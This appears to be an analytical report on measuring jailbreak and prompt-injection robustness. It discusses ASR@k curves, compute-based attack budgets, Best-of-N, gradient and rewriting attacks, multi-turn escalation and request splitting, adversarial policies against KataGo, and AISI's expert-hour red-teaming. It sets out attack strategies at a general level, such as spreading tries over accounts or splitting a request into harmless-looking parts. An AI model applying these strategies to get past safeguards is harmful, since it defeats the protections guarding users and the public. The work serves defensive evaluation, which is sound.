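Under a Beta distribution, every request has some chance of success, so the model predicts that ASR will approach 100 per cent as the number of tries grows. The paper offers an extension in which a share π of requests never succeeds, so ASR levels off at 1 − π. However, a small sample can hardly distinguish a success rate of zero from a very low one. If 100 independent tries at a request all fail, its success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

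*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law altogether. In Biroli's model, the success rates approximately follow a log-normal distribution, which contains fewer extremely low rates than a Beta distribution. The exponent then rises slowly with N, and the most resistant requests succeed after fewer tries than a power law with a fixed exponent predicts. This would explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the most vulnerable models, and why most of the forecasts based on the Beta distribution (nine of twelve) were also too low.

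Biroli fitted the model to at most 100 variations per request and extrapolated successfully to 10,000. But the five AI models in the study were small, and most experiments added noise to a model's internal representation of the text, which requires access to the weights. It is still unknown whether the drifting exponent also describes large commercial models.

Biroli also points out that in a finite test set, such as one with 159 requests, only the few hardest remain unbroken after enough tries. The failure rate then falls exponentially, as it does for a single request. Such a drop at the end of a curve may come from the size of the test set rather than from a change in how the attack works.

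### When tries are not independent

All of these forecasts assume that each try is an independent draw. If 10 per cent of a request's possible wordings succeed half the time and the rest never succeed, an average try succeeds 5 per cent of the time. With 100 tries, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 99 per cent using 100 different wordings once each, 65 per cent using ten wordings ten times each, and only 10 per cent using one wording 100 times.

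Hughes and colleagues saw this effect in their tests. Over 500 tries on text requests, varying the text produced an ASR 3.5 to 22 times as high as repeating the plain request. When they set the model's randomness to zero, repeating the plain request barely helped.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore recommends counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by the number of tries. A result near 1 means the tries produced different answers, and the paper's main experiments scored between 0.97 and 1.00. This check catches repeated responses, but a hundred differently worded refusals would pass it.

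Tries can also depend on each other in a way that helps the attacker. Someone who reads each refusal and changes tactics may have a better chance on the tenth try than on the first. In Hughes and colleagues' tests, 10,000 random tries succeeded on 52 per cent of requests against a defence called Circuit Breakers. In a separate study, Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat the same defence every time.

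Repeated tries also magnify the effect of a judge's mistakes. If a model never gives harmful help but an automated judge wrongly flags one answer in 1,000, and these errors are independent, the measured ASR@1000 will be 63 per cent. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged answer by hand for this reason. However, the search had already stopped at each false alarm, and some of their curves level off at large N only because those requests never received their remaining tries.

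The choice of judge can shift a result even when there are no clear mistakes. In the Beta study, random variation against Llama 3.1 8B had an ASR@1000 of 97.6 per cent under one judge and 88.0 per cent under the other. Both judges gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so a partial answer and a complete set of instructions could each count as one success. The paper suggests extending the method to several levels of severity but did not test this.

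### Eleven attacks with the same number of calls

Published attacks usually come with their own search settings, including the number of tries. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) re-tested eleven attacks with a shared limit of 100 calls to the target model, counting each answer as one call. Three attacks use a fixed list of five or eight templates and stop when the list runs out. One is Best-of-N, and the other seven use a second language model to write or improve the tries. The tests covered five models and 200 HarmBench requests.

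Which attack had the higher success rate depended on the budget and the target model. On Llama 3.1 8B, one of the model-driven attacks reached 60.5 per cent after five calls, compared with 43.5 per cent for Best-of-N. After 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0 per cent to the other attack's 91.5 per cent. On GPT-4o, the same model-driven attack had the higher rate after 100 calls, at 85.0 per cent compared with 54.5 per cent for Best-of-N.

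Complicated attacks often did worse than simple ones. Averaged over the five models, the best set of templates reached 90.7 per cent with eight calls, and Best-of-N reached 81.3 per cent with up to 100. Six of the seven model-driven attacks scored between 27.7 and 70.3 per cent. The seventh reached 98.7 per cent with an average of 3.9 calls to the target per request. It needed so few because it first made many calls to its own attack model. He and colleagues therefore report the two kinds of call separately. They prefer calls to the target as the main unit because every black-box attack needs them and anyone can count them, while outsiders cannot observe how much computation a closed model uses.

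One automated judge scored all of these results, so the exact percentages depend on how strict it was. Its strictness is less likely to explain the reversals, because it scored both attacks at both budgets.

### Conversations

The Fair ASR tests were single-turn, meaning the target received only the current message on each call. A real user can continue a conversation, and the model then receives its own earlier answers along with each new message. Multi-turn tests use conversations like this.

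The networking company Cisco ran both single-turn and multi-turn tests, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the results in May. The multi-turn strategies included role-play, gradual escalation, and splitting a request into parts that the attacker later puts together. They succeeded 88.3 per cent of the time against Grok 4.1 Fast, and 43.5 per cent with the model's reasoning mode on. Cisco's researchers found no public benchmark or model card that captured this difference, and they asked developers to document how such settings affect safety. Cisco also found concentrations of failures in the single-turn tests.

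Single-turn and multi-turn results can move in different directions from one model to the next. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model gave harmless responses slightly less often than its predecessor, Opus 5, in single-turn tests, mainly on requests about illegal substances. In multi-turn tests, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

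Conversations also make attempts harder to count. Ten conversations of ten messages each can be counted as ten attempts or as 100 calls. If a multi-turn attack beats a single message, the tester can't tell whether the conversation helped or the attacker just had more chances. A fair comparison would give the single-turn attacker the same number of calls. Even then, an attacker who splits a request into harmless-looking parts may get what they want without any single answer being harmful, and a judge that reads answers one at a time would record the attack as a failure.

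### Attempt counts in system cards

Several of Anthropic's system cards (a developer's accounts of how it tested its models) give the success rate of prompt injection at more than one number of tries. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports three such rates for one model, from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The last column is calculated from the independent-tries formula.

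| Tries | Measured ASR, Claude Opus 4.5 | ASR if every case had a 4.7% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The two columns are close at ten tries and far apart at 100. This may be because some cases are much harder than others, or because the later tries were too similar to the earlier ones. The three totals are not enough to distinguish these explanations. If the power law held from ten tries onward, α would be about 0.25 and ASR@1000 would be about 79 per cent, though two points are a weak basis for a forecast.

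The attacker in this benchmark probably did not adapt between tries. Anthropic lists an external benchmark for tool-using models in the table of contents of one of its system cards, separately from its tests with adaptive attackers, which cover coding, computer use and web browsing.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results for newer models from a separate benchmark. The ASR of Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 0.5 per cent at one try to 5.5 per cent at 15, and that of Opus 5 rose from 0.2 to 2.0 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 20.0 per cent within 15 tries. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in its card. The Opus 4.5 results come from a different test, so these figures cannot be used to measure progress since that model.

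An adaptive attacker can succeed much more often on a single try. VentureBeat reports that in a coding environment, Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03 per cent of single tries, or 2.09 per cent with additional safeguards. The same model's rate on the general benchmark was 0.5 per cent. Both the attackers and the environments differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of adapting, but it does show that single-try rates from different tests aren't directly comparable.

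The environment alone can make a large difference to the ASR, which a single figure for the model would hide. VentureBeat also reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 over 200 tries. In a restricted coding environment, every try failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, the first try succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the ASR within 200 tries was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

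TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, which gives an average success rate of 3.77 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol for instructions hidden in material that the model reads. If that were ASR@1 and the tries were independent, ASR@100 could be anywhere from 3.77 to 98 per cent. The low end assumes that attacks always succeed in a few cases and never in the others, and the high end assumes that every case has the same rate. A reader cannot narrow this range without a second figure at a larger number of tries.

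### What a count of tries leaves out

Some tries are more likely to succeed than others. The software developer Willison (2026) discusses a case in which 6,000 attempts at prompt injection all failed. If these had been independent tries with equal chances, the success rate would almost certainly be below 0.05 per cent. But as Willison notes, there is no guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would also fail, because their tries would have a different success rate.

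A count of tries also omits how long they take and the risk of making them. Commercial services limit how often a customer may call a model, and repeated attacks can lead to warnings or a suspended account, as He and colleagues point out. At a limit of 100 calls a day, 10,000 tries take 100 days.

Bans also change how success grows with the number of tries. Suppose, using invented figures, that each try has a 1 per cent chance of success and each failure carries a 5 per cent risk of a permanent ban. An attacker with one account then has only a 17 per cent chance of succeeding before being banned, even if willing to keep trying indefinitely. Ten accounts, used one after another, raise this to 84 per cent. The attacker's real budget is now the number of accounts, and a test that allows 1,000 uninterrupted tries does not measure how success depends on that number.

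Finally, ASR@k assumes that the attacker spends all k tries on one goal. In the earlier example, where half of the requests had a 2 per cent success rate and half had zero, an attacker who wanted one particular answer had a 43 per cent chance of getting it within 100 tries. An attacker who would accept any harmful answer can choose a new request at random each time, so every try has a 1 per cent chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 63 per cent.

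With prompt injection, the attacker can also spread the tries over many users. Hidden text on a popular web page might reach 10,000 people's AI assistants once each. If 0.2 per cent of the assistants obeyed it, the attack would succeed against about 20 people, and a limit on tries per account would have stopped none of the attempts.

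## Computation: what attackers and defenders spend

Two attacks can make the same number of queries while one uses more than fifty times as much computation as the other. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore measure computation directly, in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A language model with N parameters needs about 2 × N × L FLOPs to process L tokens, or word fragments. For example, a model with 8 billion parameters uses about 4 trillion FLOPs (4 TFLOPs) to write a 250-token answer.

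The tests covered three kinds of attack. A template attack puts the request into one of several stock wordings. A rewriting attack has a second language model rephrase the request after each refusal. A gradient attack uses the target's weights to search for text that makes a refusal less likely. Each step of the template attack runs the target once. Each step of the gradient attack does the same, plus computation equivalent to 131 shorter runs of about 100 tokens each. For a target with 8 billion parameters, this adds about 210 TFLOPs. A step of either attack counts as one query.

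### The risk-compute curve

A risk-compute curve is a robustness curve that measures the attacker's budget as average computation per request. In an invented example, an attacker pursues 100 requests, each step on a request takes 10 TFLOPs, and the attacker stops work on a request once it succeeds. Forty requests succeed at the first step, so the curve passes through 40 per cent at 10 TFLOPs. The attacker takes a second step on the other 60, which raises the average to 16 TFLOPs. Twenty of those succeed, so the curve passes through 60 per cent at 16 TFLOPs. More than half of the requests have now succeeded, so the "compute to 50% risk" is 16 TFLOPs.

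Ehghaghi and colleagues also report an attack's average efficiency, which is high if the attack achieves much of its success at small budgets. Their formula divides the area under the curve by the largest average computation. That gives an average success rate, but their results are in risk per TFLOP, which implies a second division by computation. The measure is useful where an attack never reaches 50 per cent. On one model, neither the gradient attack nor the rewriting attack reached it in ten steps, but the rewriting attack was seven times as efficient.

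The study covered ten open-weight models from three families, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The requests were 200 from HarmBench and 100 from a similar collection, JailbreakBench. No attack had more than ten steps, and every test ran with ten different random seeds. These are the HarmBench results for the smallest and largest of the Qwen2.5 models:

| Attack | Compute to 50% risk, 0.5B parameters | Compute to 50% risk, 7B parameters | Increase | ASR within ten steps, 0.5B → 7B |
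|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 20.0 TFLOPs | 399.7 TFLOPs | 20× | 99% → 73% |
| Rewriting | 15.5 TFLOPs | 38.9 TFLOPs | 2.5× | 99% → 97% |
| Template | 8.2 TFLOPs | 22.8 TFLOPs | 2.8× | 99% → 94% |

The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so its owner needs about 15 times as much computation to run it for every user. The computation needed for the gradient attack rose by a somewhat larger factor, and that for the other two attacks by much smaller ones. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model well against attacks that need a lot of computation but poorly against those that need little.

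Part of this pattern comes from how compute is counted. Nearly all the compute in a gradient attack goes to running the target, so a target 15 times as large makes each step take far more compute even if it resists no better. In the template attack, the target accounts for only a small part of the total. A 0.5-billion-parameter model uses just 0.25 TFLOPs to write 250 tokens, and most of the other 8 TFLOPs presumably went to the judge, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that read every answer. For an attacker who reads the answers without a judge, compute would increase by much more than 2.8 times.

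The absolute figures also need caution. According to the paper, the judge reads about 2,000 tokens on average. By the paper's own formula, each verdict would then take 32 TFLOPs, which is more than several of the totals it reports for entire attacks.

### Later training that lowered robustness

Models of equal size are easier to compare, because each run of the target takes about the same compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four versions of Tulu3, an 8-billion-parameter model released after each stage of its training. The base model had only learned to continue text. Its developers then trained it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), on people's and models' preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Each cell gives the compute needed to reach 50% risk, in TFLOPs, then the ASR within ten steps.

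| Training stage | Gradient | Rewriting | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Preference training | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |

Supervised fine-tuning increased the computation needed for every attack, but the later training stages reversed part of that increase. The final version, which developers would normally release, took half as much computation to break with templates as the version two stages earlier. The same decline appeared on JailbreakBench. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few attacks and that rewards for correct answers weakened the model's tendency to refuse, but they did not test either explanation.

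Safety training also had mixed effects. Additional reinforcement learning for safety raised the compute needed to reach 50% risk on Qwen3-4B from 31.3 to 44.8 TFLOPs for the rewriting attack and from 21.2 to 24.5 for templates. The gradient attack never reached 50% risk against the original model but reached it against the safety-trained version after 189 TFLOPs. The safety training had used attacks written in natural language, whereas a gradient attack can produce strings that no person would write. Protection also varied by subject. With templates, the safety-trained model took about five times as much compute to break on harassment as on cybercrime.

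An attacker without the target's weights can run a gradient attack on a substitute model and send the result to the target. This succeeded against Qwen3-8B on 15 per cent of the HarmBench requests and 6 per cent of the JailbreakBench ones. The success rate levelled off after a few steps, so further computation on the substitute model, up to the ten-step limit, raised it little.

All of these models are small by current standards, and a determined attacker would run more than ten steps. None of the three attacks was tailored to a particular defence, and a tailored attack would probably have needed less computation per success.

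### Fitting a scaling law to jailbreaks

Larger budgets show where an attack stops improving. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, ran four attacks on Llama 3.1 8B using 200 harmful requests and budgets of thousands of TFLOPs. GPT-5 scored each answer from 1 (a refusal or an irrelevant reply) to 10 (full compliance). The paper calls the average score attack success rate (ASR), but it is not the share of requests on which the attack succeeded. An average of 5.5 could come from an even mix of refusals and full compliance, or from 200 partly compliant answers.

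The average score S rose quickly at first and then levelled off, and they fitted it with a saturating exponential:

S(B) = a + b × (1 − e^(−cB))

B is the computation spent, a is the score at the start of the fitted curve, and a + b is the ceiling that the curve approaches. The rate c determines how quickly the score approaches the ceiling. The score has covered half of the distance from a to the ceiling at B50 = ln 2 / c, and 95 per cent of it at about 3/c. For the rewriting attack, c was 0.000498 per TFLOP, so B50 was about 1,391 TFLOPs.

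| Attack | Start (a) | Ceiling (a + b) | B50, TFLOPs | TFLOPs to reach a score of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 9.11 | 9.80 | 1,391 | already above 8 |
| Evolutionary search | 7.17 | 8.92 | 2,848 | about 2,650 |
| Best-of-N | 3.79 | 8.83 | 1,322 | about 3,440 |
| Gradient | 3.19 | 5.16 | 3,221 | never |

The last column, calculated from the fitted curves, shows why B50 is a poor guide to which attack needs the least computation. Best-of-N has less than half the B50 of the evolutionary search, which breeds and selects wordings over many generations, but it starts so much lower that it needs more computation to reach 8. The rewriting attack needed the least computation to reach 8 and the gradient attack the most, although only the gradient attack had access to the weights. Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that gradient attacks needed the most computation, so access to the weights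 doesn't guarantee that an attack will need little computation.

The ranking changed under a second score, for which GPT-5 rated from 0 to 10 how closely the answer matched the content the attacker wanted, whether or not it broke any rule. Best-of-N had the highest ceiling on this score, at 5.38, followed by rewriting at 3.86 and the gradient attack at 1.46. A rewritten request can drift from the original goal, and the model may then give an answer that breaks the rules but is of little use to the attacker.

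In this study, larger models did not take more compute to break. The rewriting attack had a ceiling between 9.80 and 9.95 on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and its B50 was 1,093, 930 and 1,027 TFLOPs respectively. Model family made far more difference than size. At similar sizes, the attack started at 9.43 on Gemma 3 and at 1.40 on Llama 3.2, where the fitted ceiling was only 7.26. That ceiling is an extrapolation, because the Llama curve would not come close to it until 18,595 TFLOPs, well beyond the largest budget tested.

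Under a saturating exponential, the success rate levels off at a ceiling, whereas under the power law for repeated tries it keeps rising slowly as the hardest requests eventually succeed. Of the four attacks, the exponential fitted Best-of-N least well (R² = 0.91, where 1 is a perfect fit), and Hughes and colleagues had found a power law for that attack. The two studies measured success differently, so this doesn't settle which form is right, but the weaker fit is a reason not to treat a fitted ceiling as proof that more computation wouldn't help the attacker.

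### Both sides' spending in Go

These studies keep the defender's computation fixed while the attacker's increases. Experiments with the board game Go measure both. KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, and it picks each move using a neural network and a search through possible continuations. The depth of search is usually measured in visits, the number of positions examined per move. KataGo can therefore use computation once in training and again on every move.

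In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. It learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones, which KataGo then failed to protect. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo in each of 1,000 games in which KataGo did not search.

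Training the adversary that beat the Go program KataGo took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor, here a V100). Wang, Gleave and colleagues put this at 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, estimate KataGo's training at 21,681 GPU-days, which would make the share 10 per cent. Either figure is an upper limit on the computation needed to beat KataGo, because a better method might need less.

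Deeper search gave KataGo little protection for the amount of computation it required. The adversary always used 600 visits. It won 97 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, which is already enough for superhuman play, 82 per cent when KataGo used a million, and 72 per cent when it used ten million. At ten million visits, KataGo was doing about 2,400 times as much search as at 4,096 and needed over an hour per move on a good home computer.

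A simple rule that forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result was a better defense. An earlier adversary, trained for 20 GPU-days, had won by tricking KataGo into passing too soon. Once the rule was in place, that adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. The adversary that replaced it trained for 164 GPU-days before it first beat KataGo with KataGo's search turned off. The rule took almost no computation and increased the training an attacker needed about eightfold.

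KataGo's developer responded to the ring attack with adversarial training. From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of KataGo's practice games started from positions typical of the attack, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, so the researchers trained new ones against each defended version. Tseng and colleagues also built their own defended version over nine rounds, each time training an adversary to attack KataGo and training KataGo to resist it.

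| Version of KataGo | Adversary's training, as a share of KataGo's | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | 10% | 97% | – |
| May 2023, five months of defence | 13% | 47% | – |
| December 2023, one year of defence | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024, 1.4 years of defence | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 59% | 42% |

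Whether the defender used computation more efficiently than the attacker depends on which training is counted. KataGo's total training nearly doubled between June 2022 and May 2024, while the attacker's total rose by about two thirds, from 2,223 to 3,671 GPU-days. But most of KataGo's training was to make it stronger in general. If a practice game from a ring position takes as much computation as any other, then even if such games made up half of one per cent of the training between December 2022 and May 2024, they took only about 90 GPU-days. The attacker used about 1,450 GPU-days more than before and got a less reliable attack.

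The developer needed so little computation to defend because other people had already found the attack. In the nine-round experiment, Tseng and colleagues had to find each attack themselves, which took 18 times as much computation as teaching KataGo to resist. The whole process added about 6,600 GPU-days to KataGo's training. The final adversary's total was about 5,100 GPU-days more than the original adversary's, so the attacker's computation rose by somewhat less than the defender's.

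How much this defence helped also varied with the depth of search. A new adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, was winning over 60 per cent of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat undefended KataGo. After 1,401 GPU-days it won 81 per cent at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, however, it won only 4 per cent. The defence would therefore have looked useless if tested only at 512 visits, and nearly complete if tested only at 4,096.

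Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the weakness depended on the type of neural network. They trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, a different design from KataGo's, for 563 GPU-days. Adapting the original adversary to this program took about 410 GPU-days. The adapted adversary won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, so the weakness isn't limited to KataGo's type of network. They suspect that it comes from learning only by self-play.

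The attacker trains the adversary once and can reuse the result. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program without a computer's help. The computation needed to discover an attack may therefore be a poor guide to how much is needed to repeat it.

### Model size and adversarial training

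Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which makes it an unusually easy setting for a defender. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) looked for a similar exchange rate in language models. It tested models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on tasks with two possible answers, such as whether an email is spam. It counted an attack as a success only if the model was right before the attack and wrong after it.

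Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. In a film-review task, a gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model of the Pythia family and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. In a spam task, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference when the task was to say which of two words was longer. Larger models consistently did better in the one test of refusing harmful requests, but those models had already had safety training.

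Adversarial training made the models more robust. Larger models learned from fewer examples but needed more computation to process each one, so the smaller models gained more robustness per unit of computation.

Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs for a 2 per cent success rate as the defender uses more computation for adversarial training. They plotted both amounts on logarithmic scales, where a slope of 1 means that the attacker has to double computation whenever the defender does. For the spam task, the slope was below 1 at every model size, so the attacker's computation had to grow by a smaller proportion than the defender's. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, the defender would have to use four times as much computation to make the attacker use twice as much.

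Even with a slope below 1, the attacker may use more compute in total than the defender. The defender does adversarial training once, while in these tests the attacker ran a separate search for every message. A spammer with a million emails would have to run a million searches, unless one trick worked on many of them.

The attacker's advantage also shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models with adversarial training might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. This suggestion extrapolates the trend beyond the model sizes they measured, and the trend comes from classification tasks where the attacker only had to change the model's answer.

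### Longer reasoning

A developer can also have a model reason for longer before it answers, much as KataGo can search more deeply. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this with two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They let the models spend more computation on reasoning, regardless of the attack, without adversarial training for the tasks. A variety of attacks succeeded less often as a result, with success rates in many cases falling towards zero, though there were important exceptions. The researchers also explored new attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

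Later work found the same benefit in open models, though the size of the benefit varied. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked material resembles the model's training data. It reports that the gain from reasoning grew as the underlying model became more robust, and that model size did not explain the difference. A developer might therefore get more from combining some adversarial training with longer reasoning than from either alone.

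In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed that longer reasoning can protect smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But the benefit depended on keeping the intermediate reasoning hidden. When the attacker had access to it, longer reasoning used more of the defender's compute and consistently made the models less robust. A robustness claim about a reasoning model therefore needs to include both how long the model reasons and whether the attacker can see the reasoning.

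If a fixed attack succeeds less often when a model reasons longer, that shows that reasoning helps, but not how much the attacker's budget must grow to offset it. To measure that, a tester would have to increase the attacker's budget until the old success rate returned, then compare that increase with the increase in the defender's reasoning. The defender's increase also has to include ordinary use. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a provider that doubles the reasoning time for everyone also doubles it for the 9,999 requests that aren't attacks.

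## Expert hours: the UK AI Security Institute's tests

A budget measured in computation leaves out human work, even though people in Nasr and colleagues' competition found attacks that an automated search had missed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, measures human work in hours. Its red team, a group of experts who pose as attackers, tries to get past a model's safeguards and records how long this takes.

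The team is looking for a universal jailbreak, a single reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons. The team's leader, Xander Davies, explained in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that a harmful project takes many exchanges with a model, so an attacker needs a method that works consistently. A single toxic reply therefore doesn't count. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak is an inverse measure, like the "compute to 50% risk" of Ehghaghi and colleagues.

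### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known result, from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. In each test, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would make the model comply with a high share of requests about biological misuse. This took the expert 10 minutes on the earlier model and more than 7 hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, so a difference in their effectiveness doesn't explain the difference in time.

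However, the expert found and applied an already public weakness on the earlier model, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one. The 10 minutes therefore leave out the time somebody else spent discovering the public weakness. If the earlier model's developer had blocked that attack, the same test might have taken one hour or six, and the ratio would have been much smaller. The comparison shows that the later model resisted publicly known attacks, which is a real improvement, but it doesn't show that new attacks had become 40 times as hard to find.

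AISI also notes that biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects, and that a novice would probably need far longer than an expert. It adds that a high rate of compliance doesn't mean the answers were accurate or that a novice could use them. The later model's safeguards still failed, as did those of every other system AISI had tested.

### What makes a model take longer

Davies also reports that some recent models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while others, from different companies, took about 5 hours. Times also varied by subject on a single model, where a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 5 hours and one for other kinds of harm took about 10 minutes. A five-hour figure for that model would be right for the first subject and 30 times too high for the second. Davies thinks this is one reason outsiders get conflicting impressions. A developer reports strong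 results on biological weapons, and within days people post toxic answers on some other subject.

He attributes the gains mainly to targeted investment by the companies, such as separate classifiers that check conversations for harmful content, and much less to the models' growing intelligence. AISI tested some researchers' expectation that a sufficiently capable model would see through attempts to manipulate it. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition that it ran with the security firm Gray Swan. More capable models tended to do slightly better, but differences in GPQA score accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

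That figure is limited evidence because it comes from attack success rates, not hours, and GPQA is only one measure of capability, which Davies calls flawed. It also contains no data on investment, so it can count against one explanation but can't support the other. The comparison within a single model is better evidence for Davies's view, because the time differed by a factor of 30 between the two tests while the model's capability stayed the same.

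Even there, investment may not be the whole explanation. AISI notes that some subjects are easier to defend because they have fewer legitimate uses. A company can block most detailed questions about making a pathogen more dangerous without annoying many customers, but it can't do the same with questions about computer security. A more capable main model can even help the attacker, if it can read a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't.

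### Results from 2026

The published times for 2026 come from tests of OpenAI's models and concern cyberattacks, so they don't continue the biological series. In February, OpenAI reported that AISI had developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in about 10 hours of manual work. The jailbreak was a single message, and it succeeded on 77.8 per cent of a set of forbidden requests that OpenAI had supplied when AISI allowed up to 200 tries per request.

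The 200 tries may make this jailbreak weaker than the 10-hour figure alone suggests. If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have had only about a 0.75 per cent chance of working. An attacker would then have to send many forbidden requests for each answer, which is risky because OpenAI records suspicious behaviour for each account and can suspend the user.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports a stronger jailbreak that took less time to develop. AISI's experts developed it in six hours, and it produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI provided, including in longer tasks where the model acted over several turns. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify that the final set-up worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore applies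 to the safeguards before those changes.

A New York Times article, republished in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), also reports that it took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably in the same test. The reporter watched four of the institute's experts attack another, unnamed model. They questioned it in various ways, and when it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of prompts.

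OpenAI's phrase "six hours of expert red-teaming" could mean six hours of elapsed time or six hours of labour. If four people work together for six hours, the attack takes 24 hours of labour. If one person starts a program and reads the results six hours later, the attack takes perhaps one hour of labour, plus some computation.

There is less information about how long it takes to jailbreak newer models. The security vendor Penligent writes that, according to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6, describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no expert hours. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with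 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports how often the model withstands all n attempts by an adaptive attacker, which is 1 − ASR@n. These tests cover the main model without the classifiers that protect it in normal use, whereas AISI's attack on GPT-5.3-Codex also had to get past OpenAI's monitoring system. Nobody can convert one kind of result into the other, so the published figures don't show even roughly how many hours an expert would need to attack Astra successfully.

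### How rough the measure is

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. One problem is that each published time seems to come from a single search, and the length of a search can depend heavily on luck. Suppose two models are equally hard to break and a tester is as likely to succeed in any one minute as in any other. One search will then take at least ten times as long as the other in about 18 per cent of such pairs, and at least 40 times as long in about 5 per cent.

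Experts don't search blindly, so real times may vary less than this. AISI has also tested many systems, and its general conclusions don't rest on a single pair of models. But a tenfold difference between two companies' models, such as 30 minutes versus 5 hours, is weak evidence if each figure comes from one attempt.

Several independent teams would give a much better measurement. If ten equally skilled teams attacked the same version, and three had succeeded by 5 hours and a total of seven by 20 hours, the estimated chance of a break would be 30 per cent at 5 hours and 70 per cent at 20. These estimates would form a robustness curve with expert time as the budget, but producing it would require ten teams of very scarce experts.

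The testers' skill and experience matter too. OpenAI noticed in its own red-teaming that more skilled groups found universal jailbreaks sooner, while less skilled groups spent longer and reported none. Experts also improve with practice. AISI had tested OpenAI's cyber safeguards in February, and what it learned may have helped it break the related safeguards of GPT-5.5 in April. The fall from ten hours to six therefore does not prove that the safeguards got weaker. The time could also stay the same while the safeguards improved, if the attackers improved equally fast. Davies says that his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders have made progress.

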